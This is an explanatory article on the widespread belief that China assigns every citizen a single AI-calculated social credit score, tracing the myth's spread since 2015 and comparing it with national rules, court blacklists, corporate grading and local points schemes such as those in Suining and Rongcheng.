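# The belief that China gives every citizen an AI-calculated social credit score

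## What people believe about the score, and where the belief came from

China's social credit system is the government's umbrella name for policies that record and publicise whether people, companies and public agencies keep the law and pay their debts. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out its main plan for the system in 2014. China has no national score for citizens, but outside the country the phrase usually refers to one. Many people believe that the Chinese state watches every citizen with AI and reduces what it sees to a single number, which then expands or limits that person's opportunities. The actual policies are easy to confuse with this imagined score because some of them do real harm.

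The belief is still current. In September 2026 the Ukrainian television channel 2+2 promoted one of its programmes with an article by Nesterenko (2026), *Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки* (roughly, "China, where even the rubbish bins watch you"). According to Nesterenko, AI street cameras, bank transactions and analysis of online behaviour all feed one giant database, and every citizen has a "life rating". Giving blood, volunteering and showing loyalty to the authorities raise the rating, while jaywalking, debts, long video game sessions and careless online comments lower it. Nesterenko adds that people with a low rating automatically lose access to tickets for fast trains and flights, and that good schools may turn their children away. *China's social credit score*, Brussee's analysis for the Berlin think tank MERICS, quotes similar lines from European parliamentary debates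 and online commentary, including "If your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education." In a 2022 MIT Technology Review article, whose introduction Practice Source reposted, a journalist attributed much the same beliefs to most people outside China, based on impression and not a poll.

Four separate claims sit inside the belief:

1. There is one score.
2. It covers everyone in China.
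3. AI calculates it, from data on all of a person's conduct.
4. It decides who may travel, which schools will take a child and who gets a job.

Nesterenko makes all of these claims except the one about jobs, which was already circulating by 2015. Keeping the claims separate helps because one can be false while another is true. For instance, China has a great deal of AI surveillance, but surveillance alone is not a score.

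### What "credit" means

The "credit" in the system's name is *xinyong*, which means both financial credit and trustworthiness. RADII's article *Into the Black Mirror* reports that Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar of Chinese law who runs the site China Law Translate, called the English term "desperately misleading". The article also cites the legal scholar Xin Dai, who described the system as a "hodgepodge" of administrative and legal reforms.

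The rules use "credit" more narrowly than "trustworthiness" suggests. Daum compared four local regulations and found that each defines social credit information as information useful for judging whether someone complies with laws, regulations and contracts. China Digital Times excerpts his analysis in *Jeremy Daum on China's Social Credit System* (2018). Daum's colleague Jamie Horsley read the national documents similarly. Horsley writes in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* that they never define the term, but that its essence is meeting legal obligations and keeping contracts.

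A second word causes trouble too. Lending files come under *zhengxin*, which Daum translates as "credit reporting". In an interview for China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018) he explained that the central bank's personal report lists debts and obligations and gives no score. Translators nevertheless often render the Chinese term as "credit scoring", as Horsley points out, and so put a number where there is only a file. (The central bank's credit centre does offer financial credit scores as a separate product, of the kind lenders use in many countries.)

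In *Untrustworthy* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), Daum divides the system into financial credit reporting, enforcement through blacklists, and moral education, and argues that these have different goals, methods and even vocabulary. Foreign accounts of the system tend to include local scoring schemes, which Daum counts as part of moral education, and private scores such as Sesame Credit.

| Part | Who runs it | What it records | Does a person get a number? |
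| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial credit reporting | The People's Bank of China, the central bank | Loans, debts, repayment | Not in the standard report |
| Regulatory blacklists | Each regulator, for its own field | Specified serious breaches of the law | No |
| Judgment defaulter list | The Supreme People's Court | People and companies able to obey a court judgment who have not done so | No |
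| Moral education | Schools, neighbourhoods, government departments | Little; it consists of lessons, publicity and prizes for model citizens | No |
| Local scoring schemes | A few dozen cities and towns | Points for conduct, under local rules | Yes, a local one |
| Sesame Credit | Ant, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba | Shopping, payments and other customer data | Yes, for its users |

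Joint punishment does tie some of these together, because several agencies agree to restrict a blacklisted party, not only the agency that found the breach. A person on the judgment defaulter list can therefore lose access to flights and the better trains. In *Social credit overview*, Daum (2018) traced most of the penalties that foreigners had heard about to that single list. So the travel bans in the 2+2 article are real, but they follow from an unmet court judgment, not from a rating.

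### Sesame Credit

The three-digit number in many foreign stories came from Sesame Credit, which the company Ant launched in 2015. It gave each user a score between 350 and 950. Ant said the score was based on credit history, ability to pay, personal information, behavioural habits and social networks. The data came mostly from online shopping and from financial behaviour such as card repayments and money transfers, according to *Refined social credit system boosts market environment improvement*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. Users above certain thresholds could get faster loan approval or check in to a hotel without a deposit.

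Huxiu, a Chinese business site, identified three events that foreign critics conflated. In June 2014 the State Council issued its social credit plan, with 2020 as the target year. In January 2015 the central bank told eight companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to prepare personal credit businesses. Then Sesame Credit appeared. A reader who knew only this outline could reasonably conclude that the government had ordered a score for everyone by 2020 and that Sesame Credit was the prototype.

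The central bank only wanted the eight firms to find out whether other data could predict repayment, because a large part of the population (Daum had heard estimates of two thirds) had no borrowing history on which banks could base a loan. Ant's publicity went well beyond that. In an interview with Kuo (2022), *How China's laws and social credit system actually work*, Daum recalled that Ant's people promoted Sesame as a measure of whether a person could be trusted at all. He described the product as a loyalty programme "with amazing swagger".

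None of the eight firms got a licence. Daum gives two reasons in the second half of the China Law & Policy interview. Ant had a conflict of interest, since customers raised their scores by using Ant's products, and the score was a poor guide to whether people repaid loans. Daum told Kuo that even the lender closest to Sesame never used the score in its lending decisions, which seems to conflict with Beijing Review's inclusion of faster loan approvals in its list of perks. In 2018 the central bank licensed a new agency, Baihang Credit, with the eight firms as shareholders, to gather repayment data from online lenders. Sesame, the supposed prototype of the national citizen score, carried on as a rewards scheme.

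### How the story spread, 2015 to 2018

Foreign reports of a universal score began in the spring of 2015. A MetaFilter post of 5 May, *China announces it is scoring its citizens using big data* (2015), quoted a press report, apparently from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, that China was giving each of its 1.3 billion citizens a score for behaviour, and that every adult would have a "credit code" alongside an identity card from 2020. The 2020 date was right, and codes were coming, but neither the social credit code nor the national ID number is a rating. Horsley explains that the social credit code identifies companies and organisations, while individuals keep their national ID number. The early reports also included the idea that citizens would rate one another. Techdirt's *The Great Database of China* relayed it from de Volkskrant, where Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden, had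 invited readers to imagine a Chinese person rating a doctor or a professor. The Conversation's *China's plan to put two-faced citizens on credit blacklist*, also from 2015, said that every citizen would have a score by 2020.

Sesame Credit became part of the story that autumn. On 5 October Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published *China's Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans*, a post that merged Sesame Credit almost completely with the government plan. Stanley (2015) wrote that everybody had a score between 350 and 950, tied to the national identity card, and that the system was voluntary but would be compulsory by 2020. He also wrote that Alibaba and Tencent ran the system together, and that forbidden political posts by a person or their friends lowered that person's score.

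The claims about the score's range, the use of shopping data, voluntary sign-up and perks for high scorers were correct. Ant also listed social networks among its inputs. But the score belonged to one company, Tencent was developing a rival product, and none of Ant's five categories is for political opinion. The claim that scoring would be compulsory by 2020 came from applying the State Council's deadline to Ant's product.

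Stanley had hedged, writing that the basics held if the reporting was accurate. Three days later he added an update saying that people were questioning his source and that he wished he had been more explicit in his caution. By then the post had spread. On 7 October Computerworld's *Orwellian Citizen Score, China's credit score system, is a warning for Americans* (2015) had stated flatly that every citizen was being assigned such a score, and that text went out again on a mailing list on the 9th, after Stanley's update. The Week's *China's tyrannical new 'credit score' is a warning to America* also repeated the ACLU version. Stanley had said openly that he hoped the Chinese system would become "household knowledge" in the United States and serve as the example of what to avoid, as the Soviet Union once had.

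In November the Los Angeles Times' *China prepares to rank its citizens on 'social credit'* (2015) described a database that would rate everyone by 2020 on bill payment, plagiarised schoolwork, traffic offences and compliance with birth-control rules, with no way to opt out. The 2014 plan does cover fields as far apart as education and food safety, but it did not include a rating for each citizen.

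The most vivid version came at the end of the year in *Propaganda Games* (2015), an episode of the YouTube game design series Extra Credits. It presented Sesame Credit as the Chinese state's way of turning obedience into a game. In its account, sharing good economic news from a state agency or buying work shoes raised the score, while pictures of Tiananmen Square or imported anime lowered it, and a map showed users which friends were bringing their scores down. The presenter said that the scheme was opt-in and that a low score carried no penalty yet, but he raised the prospect of slower internet and barred jobs once it became compulsory. He also asked viewers in China to correct him, saying "I would love to be wrong about it" (transcript on VoiceTube). The video was nevertheless long used as teaching material. A later conference talk on social credit, subtitled on Amara, opens with it. The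 Britizen project, on a University of Southampton site, judged many of the video's scenarios to be worst-case speculation from a time without accurate information, but still credits the video as its inspiration.

By October 2016 the idea of a single score had reached a leading American newspaper. The Washington Post's *China's plan to organize its society relies on 'big data'* (2016) opened by asking readers to imagine a government that monitors everything they do and awards "a single score". Later in the article, which MCLC reproduces as *Social credit system relies on big data*, the reporting accurately described a local scheme in Suining that had graded residents from A to D, but the opening presented local experiments as a national design. Chinese officials also gave the idea some encouragement. Brussee notes that in late 2016 the State Council wrote of exploring a "personal integrity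 score management system".

"Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, came out the same month. In it, people rate each other on their phones after every encounter, and the heroine loses her flight and her place in society as her average falls. The episode is fiction and is not about China. Writers could use it to illustrate the Chinese system, but it fits badly because its ratings come from other people and no government runs them.

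Rachel Botsman's 2017 article for Wired UK gave the fullest list of consequences. As UnHerd quotes it, people with low ratings would have slower internet, restricted access to restaurants and golf courses, limits on foreign travel, trouble renting or borrowing, and some jobs closed to them. Botsman quoted the State Council's plan and correctly reported the role of eight private companies, though they had permission to prepare, not a licence. Her list resembles real restrictions on blacklisted people, especially the court's limits on high spending, but she attached those restrictions to a low score. That substitution is probably the main reason the fourth claim seemed to be supported by documents.

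The same details kept recurring through 2018. Stanley's post said that buying video games lowered a person's score. *China Social Credit System, Punishments and Rewards Explained* (Ma, 2018), in Business Insider, listed buying too many as an infraction, and Nesterenko repeated the claim in 2026. It seems to have come from an interview in which an Alibaba executive mused that heavy gamers might be less trustworthy, but Sesame never introduced such a measure. The claim about friends' posts also recurred. *China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone*, in The Atlantic, warned that a friend's anti-government post could lower a person's own score, though it described this as something the government would become technically able to do.

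The story then entered American politics. *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (Mistreanu, 2018), Simina Mistreanu's report for Foreign Policy from Rongcheng, a city with a real local scoring scheme, became part of the record of a US House hearing in July 2018. On 4 October Vice President Mike Pence described social credit as "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Pence was right that Beijing had a far-reaching programme under that name, but his claim about controlling every facet of life repeated the dystopian reading of 2015, now with the authority of the White House. He also listed social credit with internet censorship, religious persecution and the mass detentions in Xinjiang, which put a regulatory programme on a level with mass internment.

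### The corrections

Daum had been publishing corrections since 2017, and Pence's speech prompted more. In a podcast released that October, Daum called social credit "pretty mundane regulatory law" and asked why it had fascinated people abroad for so long. He later sorted the mistakes into three kinds for Asia Society's *'The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!'*. People think the system is mainly about individuals, but most of the legislation concerns companies. They assume it draws on police surveillance, but there is no sign of agencies pooling surveillance data for it. They also imagine advanced big-data technology, but the rules call for ordinary spreadsheets of existing government records and little automation.

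Horsley disputed the popular version in Foreign Policy soon after the speech, writing that there was no national score and that the system did not collect data on everybody. An adult who had never borrowed, run a business, broken the law or defaulted on a judgment was unlikely to be in the database. Shopping habits and political loyalty did not determine anyone's social credit, and Horsley traced the idea that they did to private rewards programmes. She added "at least not yet" and would not rule out a future attempt at a citizen score. In July 2019 Wired and the public-radio programme The World published a joint correction. Emmanouilidou and Matsakis (2019) told listeners to The World in *Truth about China's social credit system* that much of the Western media narrative had been "outright false".

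None of these writers thought the real system was harmless. Daum objected that the court's list treats a person who refuses to apologise the same way as a company that refuses to compensate poisoned children. He also objected that better enforcement of unjust laws, such as those on speech, makes things worse. He singled out a rule that requires internet companies to grade users of online groups by "credit level" and adjust their service accordingly. China Digital Times quotes him calling this "very new and very dangerous" and saying it was the closest the system came to the nightmare described in the press.

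How much of the foreign coverage was wrong is less certain than the corrections imply, because they rest on specialists' reading of the press, not on a count of articles. *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a measurement. It reports an experiment on 1,600 people in China that compared Western and Chinese ways of presenting the system, but it tests how framing affects Chinese readers and takes the Western portrayal as its starting point. Even three years after the first headlines, when Creemers (2018) described how the system was organised in *China's Social Credit System*, he noted that academics had not yet examined the subject.

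Evidence on why the corrections did not catch up with the belief is thin. ChinaTalk's *Blending Fact and Fiction* gives anecdotes about three journalists. Two ignored the writer when told that no scoring system existed, and the third admitted relying mainly on English-language sources because he read no Chinese. Daum told Kuo that people already dreaded a digital caste system, that *Black Mirror* had shown them one, and that "social credit" gave it a name. This explanation is plausible and fits Stanley's stated hopes for the story, but nobody has tested it. Daum had also suggested in 2018 that Beijing gains from exaggerating how much it can see, since people who expect to be caught behave better.

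Chinese state media have not always corrected this belief. When American users joined the Chinese app RedNote in large numbers in early 2025, one of their most common questions was whether China tracks its citizens and gives them a social credit score. Beijing Review answered "yes", then described a system for collecting and sharing records of legal compliance.

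## What national rules and official records show

### The 2014 plan

The plan behind most of the foreign stories is long, public and mostly about business. In its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), the State Council, China's cabinet, told every ministry and province what to have in place by 2020: credit laws and standards, credit records covering all of society, agencies that share those records, and working rewards and punishments. The commercial section is the most detailed. It covers mining, food, tax, construction, advertising and many other areas, often with requirements for credit files on firms and ways to shut out the worst offenders.

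Part of the plan concerns private individuals. The State Council wanted credit records for everyone in the country, especially people in certain professions, including lawyers, teachers, journalists, tour guides and vets. Traffic offences would go into a citizen's "sincerity file", and people who cheated to get social housing would go on a blacklist. Schools and universities would explore credit evaluations of students and link them to admissions and degrees, to curb plagiarism and exam fraud.

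The passage on the internet comes closest to describing a personal rating. In it, the State Council called for evaluating "the online behaviour of netizens", recording their credit rank, and blacklisting serious offenders, including people who spread rumours. It also wanted other fields to use this information. This was a plan to grade people on their online conduct, including what they say, but it contained no formula and no instruction to merge the result with tax, traffic and court records into one number. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a later MERICS study of the policy documents, concluded that an all-encompassing score was never part of the original plan.

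### The 2016 phrase

The exception is the State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions Concerning Strengthening the Construction of a Personal Sincerity System*, dated 23 December 2016. In one sentence of the Chinese text, the Office tells governments at all levels to explore classified management and *chengxin jifen guanli*, literally "integrity points management", both based on "personal public credit information". The English translation on Stanford's DigiChina site omits the points and has "hierarchical credit information management", while Brussee translates *jifen* as "score". *Jifen* is also the everyday word for the points on a shop's loyalty card.

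Beijing did at one time encourage officials to try scoring individuals, so it is wrong to say that it never considered the idea. But the sentence is far from creating a national citizen score. It asks governments only to explore the idea, and it sets no scale, deadline or penalty. The data would be records that public bodies hold, and the same document forbids collecting such data on individuals without legal authority.

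Other parts of the document resemble the popular accounts. The General Office suggested volunteering and charitable gifts as ways to repair a bad record, not to raise a rating. It also wanted officials to offer faster service to people whose records had been clean for three years, and extra support in education and employment to those with good records.

Specialists disagree about how ambitious Beijing's original goals were. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer thinks the early project at least appeared to aim at algorithmic judgments on everyone, with consequences in many areas of life. He says it broke up because officials in separate parts of the government fought over the data and the punishments. MERICS interprets the government's work in the same period as an effort to build files on legal compliance. The 2014 and 2016 texts are consistent with either view of the government's motives,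 since they combine sweeping language about trust with instructions to build databases.

### One debtor's path through the blacklist

The judgment defaulter list is much more concrete. The Supreme People's Court set it up in 2013 and revised its rules in 2017.

1. **Judgment.** The supplier sues and wins, and the court orders the owner to pay by a certain date.
2. **Non-payment.** She does not pay, so the supplier applies for enforcement. The court orders her to declare her assets and warns her that she may go on the list. It can also trace and freeze her bank accounts.
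3. **Spending order.** The court may now restrict her spending. She can no longer buy plane tickets, any seat on the fastest class of train, or first-class seats on other high-speed trains. The order also rules out starred hotels, golf, holidays, buying property and sending her children to expensive private schools.
4. **Listing.** For this the court must find something more, for example that she can pay and refuses, that she hid assets, or that she broke the spending order. It then publishes her name and part of her identity number in a database that anyone can search.
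5. **Joint punishment.** The court passes the entry to other agencies, which add restrictions of their own. She may lose access to government subsidies and public-sector jobs.
6. **Removal.** If she pays, the court must take her off the list within three working days. Some kinds of listing also expire after two years, or later if the debtor used violence. She can contest the listing in writing at any point.

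The fifth step is based on two documents from 2016. In May the State Council, China's cabinet, set out the general principle in its *Guiding Opinions Concerning Establishing and Perfecting Incentives for Promise-Keeping* (2016). On 25 September the general offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued further opinions on punishing people "disciplined for loss of credit", according to the law firm WilmerHale's note to clients, *China’s Emerging Social Credit System and the Role of the Courts* (2016).

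Many foreign accounts treat the third and fourth steps as one. A court can impose a spending order on a debtor who has no money, so some people who are barred from flying are not on the blacklist.

The penalties can still be badly out of proportion. MERICS cites a list from Wuhan that includes someone a court had barred from leaving the country over a debt of 593.55 yuan, less than 100 US dollars. Companies that owe billions can be on the same list. MERICS also cites a China Youth Daily survey in which 83.9% of respondents feared they could be blacklisted without knowing it.

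### How many people the lists affect

Published totals seem to contradict each other, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.43 million | All listings of judgment defaulters since 2013, including repeat listings and people since removed | June 2019 |
| 8.54 million | People on the judgment defaulter list at that moment | December 2023 |
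| About 2.46 million | New listings of judgment defaulters in one year | 2024 |
| Just over 700,000 | People and companies on any blacklist in 28 "model cities" | About 2020 |

The first figure comes from the NDRC, the planning ministry that leads social credit policy. The second is a Financial Times figure based on court data, and the third is from the Supreme People's Court, which also reported about 2.82 million removals in 2024. MERICS compiled the fourth from local data. Counts of blocked ticket purchases cause the most confusion. By June 2019 the authorities had blocked almost 27 million purchases of plane tickets and about 6 million of high-speed train tickets. Headlines sometimes turned these into millions of banned travellers, but one person can account for many blocked purchases.

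The figures are small and fairly consistent as shares of the population. The 8.54 million people are about 0.6% of the population. The model-city total is 0.5% of those cities' residents, and MERICS found that judgment defaulters made up between 70% and 90% of that total. Brussee estimated in 2023 that the system penalises about 0.3% of individuals and 1% of companies in a year. MERICS gives a similar figure for companies, with 1.1% blacklisted in 2019. These figures do not fit a system that rates everybody, although several million is still a large number of people to bar from planes and fast trains.

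### How the records move, and who decides

A national citizen score would require many agencies to pool their records in a form that a machine could combine. To test how close China was to that, MERICS researchers collected 1,456 national and provincial documents from 2003 to 2020, plus about 1,000 from cities, and compared them with what local authorities had put online. They counted 47 institutions involved in the system, some with conflicting aims.

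Only 10% to 25% of the records on various sectoral blacklists effectively reached the central database, according to a 2020 report by the consultancy Trivium that MERICS cites. Even the best-kept databases were less than 90% complete. The researchers found a foreign company listed with a serious offence on one official platform but not on another. Some model cities uploaded their lists as spreadsheets, and sometimes as images in news items. MERICS estimated that even model cities produced at most one or two real credit records per resident, although officials boasted of 50 billion pieces of credit information nationwide.

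People made the decisions in the social credit system, which MERICS says "relies heavily on human investigations, reports, and decisions" and calls the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring programmes. Official rhetoric mentioned big data and AI, but the working documents repeatedly stressed the need to build databases and share information. A 2021 change to the law on administrative penalties signalled that a human should assess evidence collected digitally. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden dissertation, likewise finds that the party's technological vision for social credit often clashed with what officials implemented.

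MERICS last updated its study in May 2022, and AI has changed a lot since then. The data problem has at least partly persisted. In March 2025 the NDRC still named inconsistent rules and "insufficient sharing" of credit information as problems, according to the government website gov.cn. Two days later, one of its deputy directors told a press conference that sharing had made progress, Xinhua reported in *China enhances social credit system to boost high-quality development* (2025). Both statements can be true, but neither includes a figure to compare with the earlier 10% to 25%.

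The most recent work on AI is a study by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published in the Journal of Sichuan Normal University in October 2026. The Indian news agency IANS summarised it in *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post. Lin describes rating systems in public administration that use data mining to score people's online and offline activity and predict risk from the scores. He argues that such a score can affect a person's healthcare, loans or access to government programmes even when it has no formal legal effect. He warns of opacity, discrimination and a gradual shift towards surveillance of behaviour.

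This serious warning from inside China makes it harder to say that the state never rates people by algorithm, but it is weak evidence for the belief. Lin seems to use "social rating" to cover more than the social credit system. The example IANS reports is a platform in Anhui province that combines databases to find poor households and deliver welfare better. Lin also says that agencies and local authorities run different systems, and that only a limited number of cities rate residents' behaviour. His argument is mostly about what could happen if officials relied on such tools without limits.

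### Abuses of the blacklists

Daum's objection about unjust laws applies even when officials follow the rules, and they have not always done so. In 2020 the authorities threatened to blacklist parents in Inner Mongolia who had taken their children out of schools that had introduced a mandatory curriculum in Mandarin. MERICS treats this as punishment for unrelated behaviour, and it is probably the clearest case of social credit being used against people in a political and ethnic dispute.

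During the Covid-19 pandemic, cities blacklisted people who evaded quarantine, refused temperature checks or hid their travel history. Some also blacklisted people for not wearing a mask. Anqing, one of the model cities, blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" after they posted a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected patient. Chinese media criticised several of these decisions as arbitrary and unrelated to credit. The authorities used the same flexibility to help debtors, by giving them a grace period before blacklisting them.

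The claim about schools in the 2+2 article also has some basis in fact. The court's order restricting spending covers fees at expensive private schools. Some public schools went further and refused places to children whose parents were on the judgment defaulter list. The court's rules don't require this, and the children themselves haven't defied any judgment.

These cases also show the limits of official evidence. No database records a parent giving in to a threat or a headteacher's quiet refusal, and MERICS knew of both from press reports. Local rules can also leave officials discretion. Ningbo's environmental blacklist, for example, covers any violation that the department "believes" should be on it. Legal texts can show what the central government ordered, and the lists show whom officials formally punished, but it is unknown how many people officials have pressured by invoking "credit".

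### What the newer rules join together

Since 2020 the central government has tried to limit this improvisation while connecting the records better. Guidelines from that year reserve the label "severe untrustworthiness" for serious violations of the law that also endanger health and safety, disrupt the market or breach national defence duties. The NDRC then began publishing two national lists, one of the data that may count as public credit information and one of the permitted penalties. New drafts of both appeared in 2026.

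The *Opinions of the General Office of the CPC Central Committee* (2025), a set of 23 measures that the Communist Party and the State Council issued jointly in March 2025, is the broadest recent statement. It makes a national platform the "general hub" for credit information, which is to be shared by default. The NDRC is to compile a complete credit record for each person or organisation covered, and one website, Credit China, is to publish the public part. The measures do not mention AI, and the only specific technology they propose for managing the records is blockchain.

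Under the measures, any penalty that takes away rights must now be based on a law or regulation, and the courts are to apply the criteria for listing judgment defaulters strictly. But a party or State Council policy document is enough to create a new blacklist, and the *Opinions* add four, for property, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts. They also call for closer credit supervision of livestreamers and independent online media, which could easily become another way to control speech.

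Under the *Opinions*, local authorities and departments that have the means may evaluate individuals' credit, for reference when giving rewards. The evaluations may not use private information or anything outside the definition of credit. This local option looks like what remains of the 2016 phrase. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) concluded that the new rules still did not match the image of a central score for every person and company.

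Most of the later rules concern companies. In November 2025 the NDRC issued measures on "credit repair", the procedure for removing a company's negative entries from the public databases. They took effect on 1 April 2026, as the law firm CMS explains in *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025). A general social credit law, which might settle the definitions, has been in preparation since 2020. NPC Observer's page tracking the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed it as "not yet enacted" in January 2026.

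Companies do get graded, and a national standard for scoring their compliance came into force in June 2025. According to Zumholz's *Comprehensive Score* (2025), such a score is specific to a region and combines penalties, blacklist entries, and environmental and tax ratings. Under the State Council General Office's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* of 29 March 2026, government bodies will in principle grade companies from A to D at least once a year, using published rules. The NDRC gives an overall grade, and each regulator gives one for its own industry. A company with a D overall cannot get an A from its regulator. Companies can appeal, and authorities may not use the grades to deny them public services they are legally entitled to.

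A good grade can bring lighter inspections, subsidies and, if banks follow the government's suggestion, cheaper credit. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) presents easier financing for small firms as one of the main aims. The plan applies only to enterprises, but it shares several features with the imagined citizen score, including a single official grade that draws on many agencies' records and affects how others treat its subject.

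The central government is integrating records, the rules for publishing and correcting them, and the grading of companies. For individuals, this means a fuller file that other agencies can see more easily, not a national score. Whether such files could later become a score is a separate question. For companies, integration also means fewer scores, because the *Implementation Plan* orders regulators to find and clear up, by the end of 2026, the ratings that local authorities created without following national industry rules.

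## What studies of local schemes and surveys of citizens show

The best evidence for the belief comes from a few places where officials gave residents points. These schemes had starting scores, lists of good and bad deeds with a value for each, letter grades and penalties.

### Suining

Suining, a county of 1.3 million people in Jiangsu province, began collecting data for its "mass credit" scores in January 2010, four years before the State Council's plan. Everyone started with 1,000 points. The county's rules listed 29 acts that changed a resident's score by 10 to 100 points, according to *Trust is good, control is better*. Residents lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy, 50 for a traffic violation, and 100 for spreading misinformation or libel. A resident with more than 970 points got an A, and one with fewer than 600 got a D. Officials were supposed to use the grades when they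 issued licences, awarded contracts and decided on welfare.

In March 2010 the county published its first results, with names and addresses, online and on the front page of the local newspaper. Some of the criticism came from state media. *New law allows public posting of citizens' credit records* (Shang, 2010), in China Daily, described a man who had lost 420 points in two months for missing 14 loan repayments. His D grade ruled out community assistance and a business licence, while an A brought priority for promotion and school places. The article quoted a law professor who called publishing the results illegal, and reported complaints that the extra points went mainly to officials. Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper known for its investigations, was harsher. Other critics compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese occupiers had issued during the war.

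So one Chinese county, Suining, did have a single score that affected residents' opportunities. At first it reached few people. Shine's *County publicly rates its residents A-D* reported that only 24 residents had a C or a D and that most people in the county had never heard of the scheme. According to the Leiden dissertation, Suining then dropped some of the deductions, kept the changes secret from the press and continued the scheme, although English-language accounts often say the county shut it down. It is unclear whether higher officials wanted the trial or the county acted on its own.

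### Rongcheng's rules in numbers

Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, launched the best-known scheme in 2014. The legal researcher En-Chia Kuo describes its rules from the city's own documents in *Social Credit System in China* (2024). By 2017 the scheme covered about 601,000 local residents, and its list for individuals had 570 ways to lose points and 150 ways to earn them.

Residents started with 1,000 points, which was an A. According to the blog Econlife (2018), they lost 5 points for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a heroic act. At that rate, a resident with no other entries would fall to a B after nine tickets and to a C after 31. But under the 2016 rules, drunk driving meant an automatic B (press accounts say C), and anyone on the court's judgment defaulter list went straight to D.

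| Grade | Points | Main consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | Above 1,050 | Free public transport; no deposit for hospital costs under 50,000 yuan |
| AA | 1,030–1,049 | Half-price public transport; no deposit for hospital costs under 20,000 yuan |
| A | 960–1,029 | The normal grade |
| B | 850–959 | Reminders, interviews and closer checks by officials |
| C | 600–849 | Loss of benefits and honours; limits on loans, public contracts and recruitment; possible loss of professional qualifications |
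| D | Below 600 | As for C |

The penalties in the table are from 2016, and the rewards are examples that Kuo lists separately. Kuo thinks the scheme's penalties largely duplicated the blacklists. That seems right for the automatic Ds, but a resident could also get a C for small offences in unrelated areas of life, whereas each blacklist covers one subject.

Local schemes relied on people and paperwork to assign points. A local official quoted in Mistreanu's article, in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), insisted that every change had to be backed by official documents. Some localities also scored residents for quarrelling with neighbours or setting off fireworks at the wrong time. Volunteers, not AI, did that scoring, according to Brussee's later essay for The China Story, *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* Rongcheng residents could ask for their score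 at an office in city hall.

Shanghai had an app that was closer to the technology in the popular accounts. *Central Planning, Local Experiments* (Ohlberg, Ahmed and Lang, 2017) describes Honest Shanghai, a facial recognition app that drew on more than 100 government sources and rated its users "very good", "good" or "bad". Using it was voluntary, and a bad rating carried no penalty.

### Inside "Meritown"

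The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied one scheme in much more depth, in a city of about one million people that they call "Meritown". They analysed the city's 2019 rulebook and 45 other local documents, and checked which of the listed offences were already against the law. Between 2019 and 2022 they also observed three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* summarises their work.

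The rulebook had 389 rules, of which 265 punished behaviour and 124 rewarded it. About two thirds of the offences already carried a legal penalty. The rest extended the local government's control to morals and everyday conduct, and staff of village and residential committees reported on matters such as rubbish disposal. During the pandemic the city quickly added rules, including a 10-point deduction for not wearing a mask. Because all points went into one total, a person who lost 50 points for abusing a family member could regain them with 300 hours of volunteering.

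The most worrying part is a list of 71 severe offences that immediately lowered a person's grade. A quarter of them were political, the largest share of any type. Two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal, though local officials often discourage it. People graded D faced police monitoring. This is solid evidence that a local scoring scheme in China could punish people for complaining about the authorities.

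The rules also treated groups differently:

- **Rural residents** faced 28% of the penalties, against 12% for urban residents. They had access to 6% of the reward opportunities, against 48%.
- **Government staff** could earn more, but the city scored them in finer detail, down to playing cards at work. They also had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion.
- **Some professions** had rules of their own. A public school teacher lost 20 points for private tutoring, and a company head could lose 50 if the firm went bankrupt.

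The group shares measure what the city could score, not how many points anyone lost. A study of one city can establish that such a scheme existed and how it worked, but not how common it was. Meritown is also an extreme case, a national model that tracked a wider range of behaviour than any other scheme in China. Its rules are so similar to Rongcheng's, including the 1,000 starting points and the automatic B for drunk driving, that it would be unwise to treat the two as independent examples.

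By two counts, most Chinese cities had no local system of this general kind. According to the Stanford summary, 19 of about 330 cities had one, or roughly 6%. Kuo reports at least 21 cities as of May 2019.

### Looking for a score in the public lists

If local scores had fed into a national rating, official websites should have shown some trace of it. For *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards* (2019), Engelmann, Chen and colleagues collected 194,829 records from Beijing's social credit website and 942 reports about good and bad behaviour from the national site, Credit China. They found nothing that tied particular behaviour to a score. This finding is more convincing because the team had not set out to debunk anything, and their paper opens by describing social credit as a future nationwide scoring system.

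They did find that every blacklist entry gave a reason, usually with a reference to a law. The most common reason was unpaid debt. The redlists, which name people and companies commended for good conduct, gave no reasons. For example, Beijing's "five-star volunteers" had each put in at least 1,500 hours, but their entries did not explain the award. The national site also listed 946 people whom the aviation authority had barred from flying for a year because of acts such as smoking on board or using a fake passport, not because of a low score.

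Two years later, a wider study by the same team, *Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System* (Engelmann, Chen and colleagues, 2021), documented 273 blacklists and 154 redlists in 30 provincial-level areas, mostly from the second half of 2019. Each area had its own server, database and page design. Most lists dealt with law enforcement and the regulation of industry, though some redlists rewarded political and moral behaviour. *Social Control in the Digital Transformation of Society* concludes from these data that moral conduct counts in redlists and some local ratings, but that no blacklist records moral failings.

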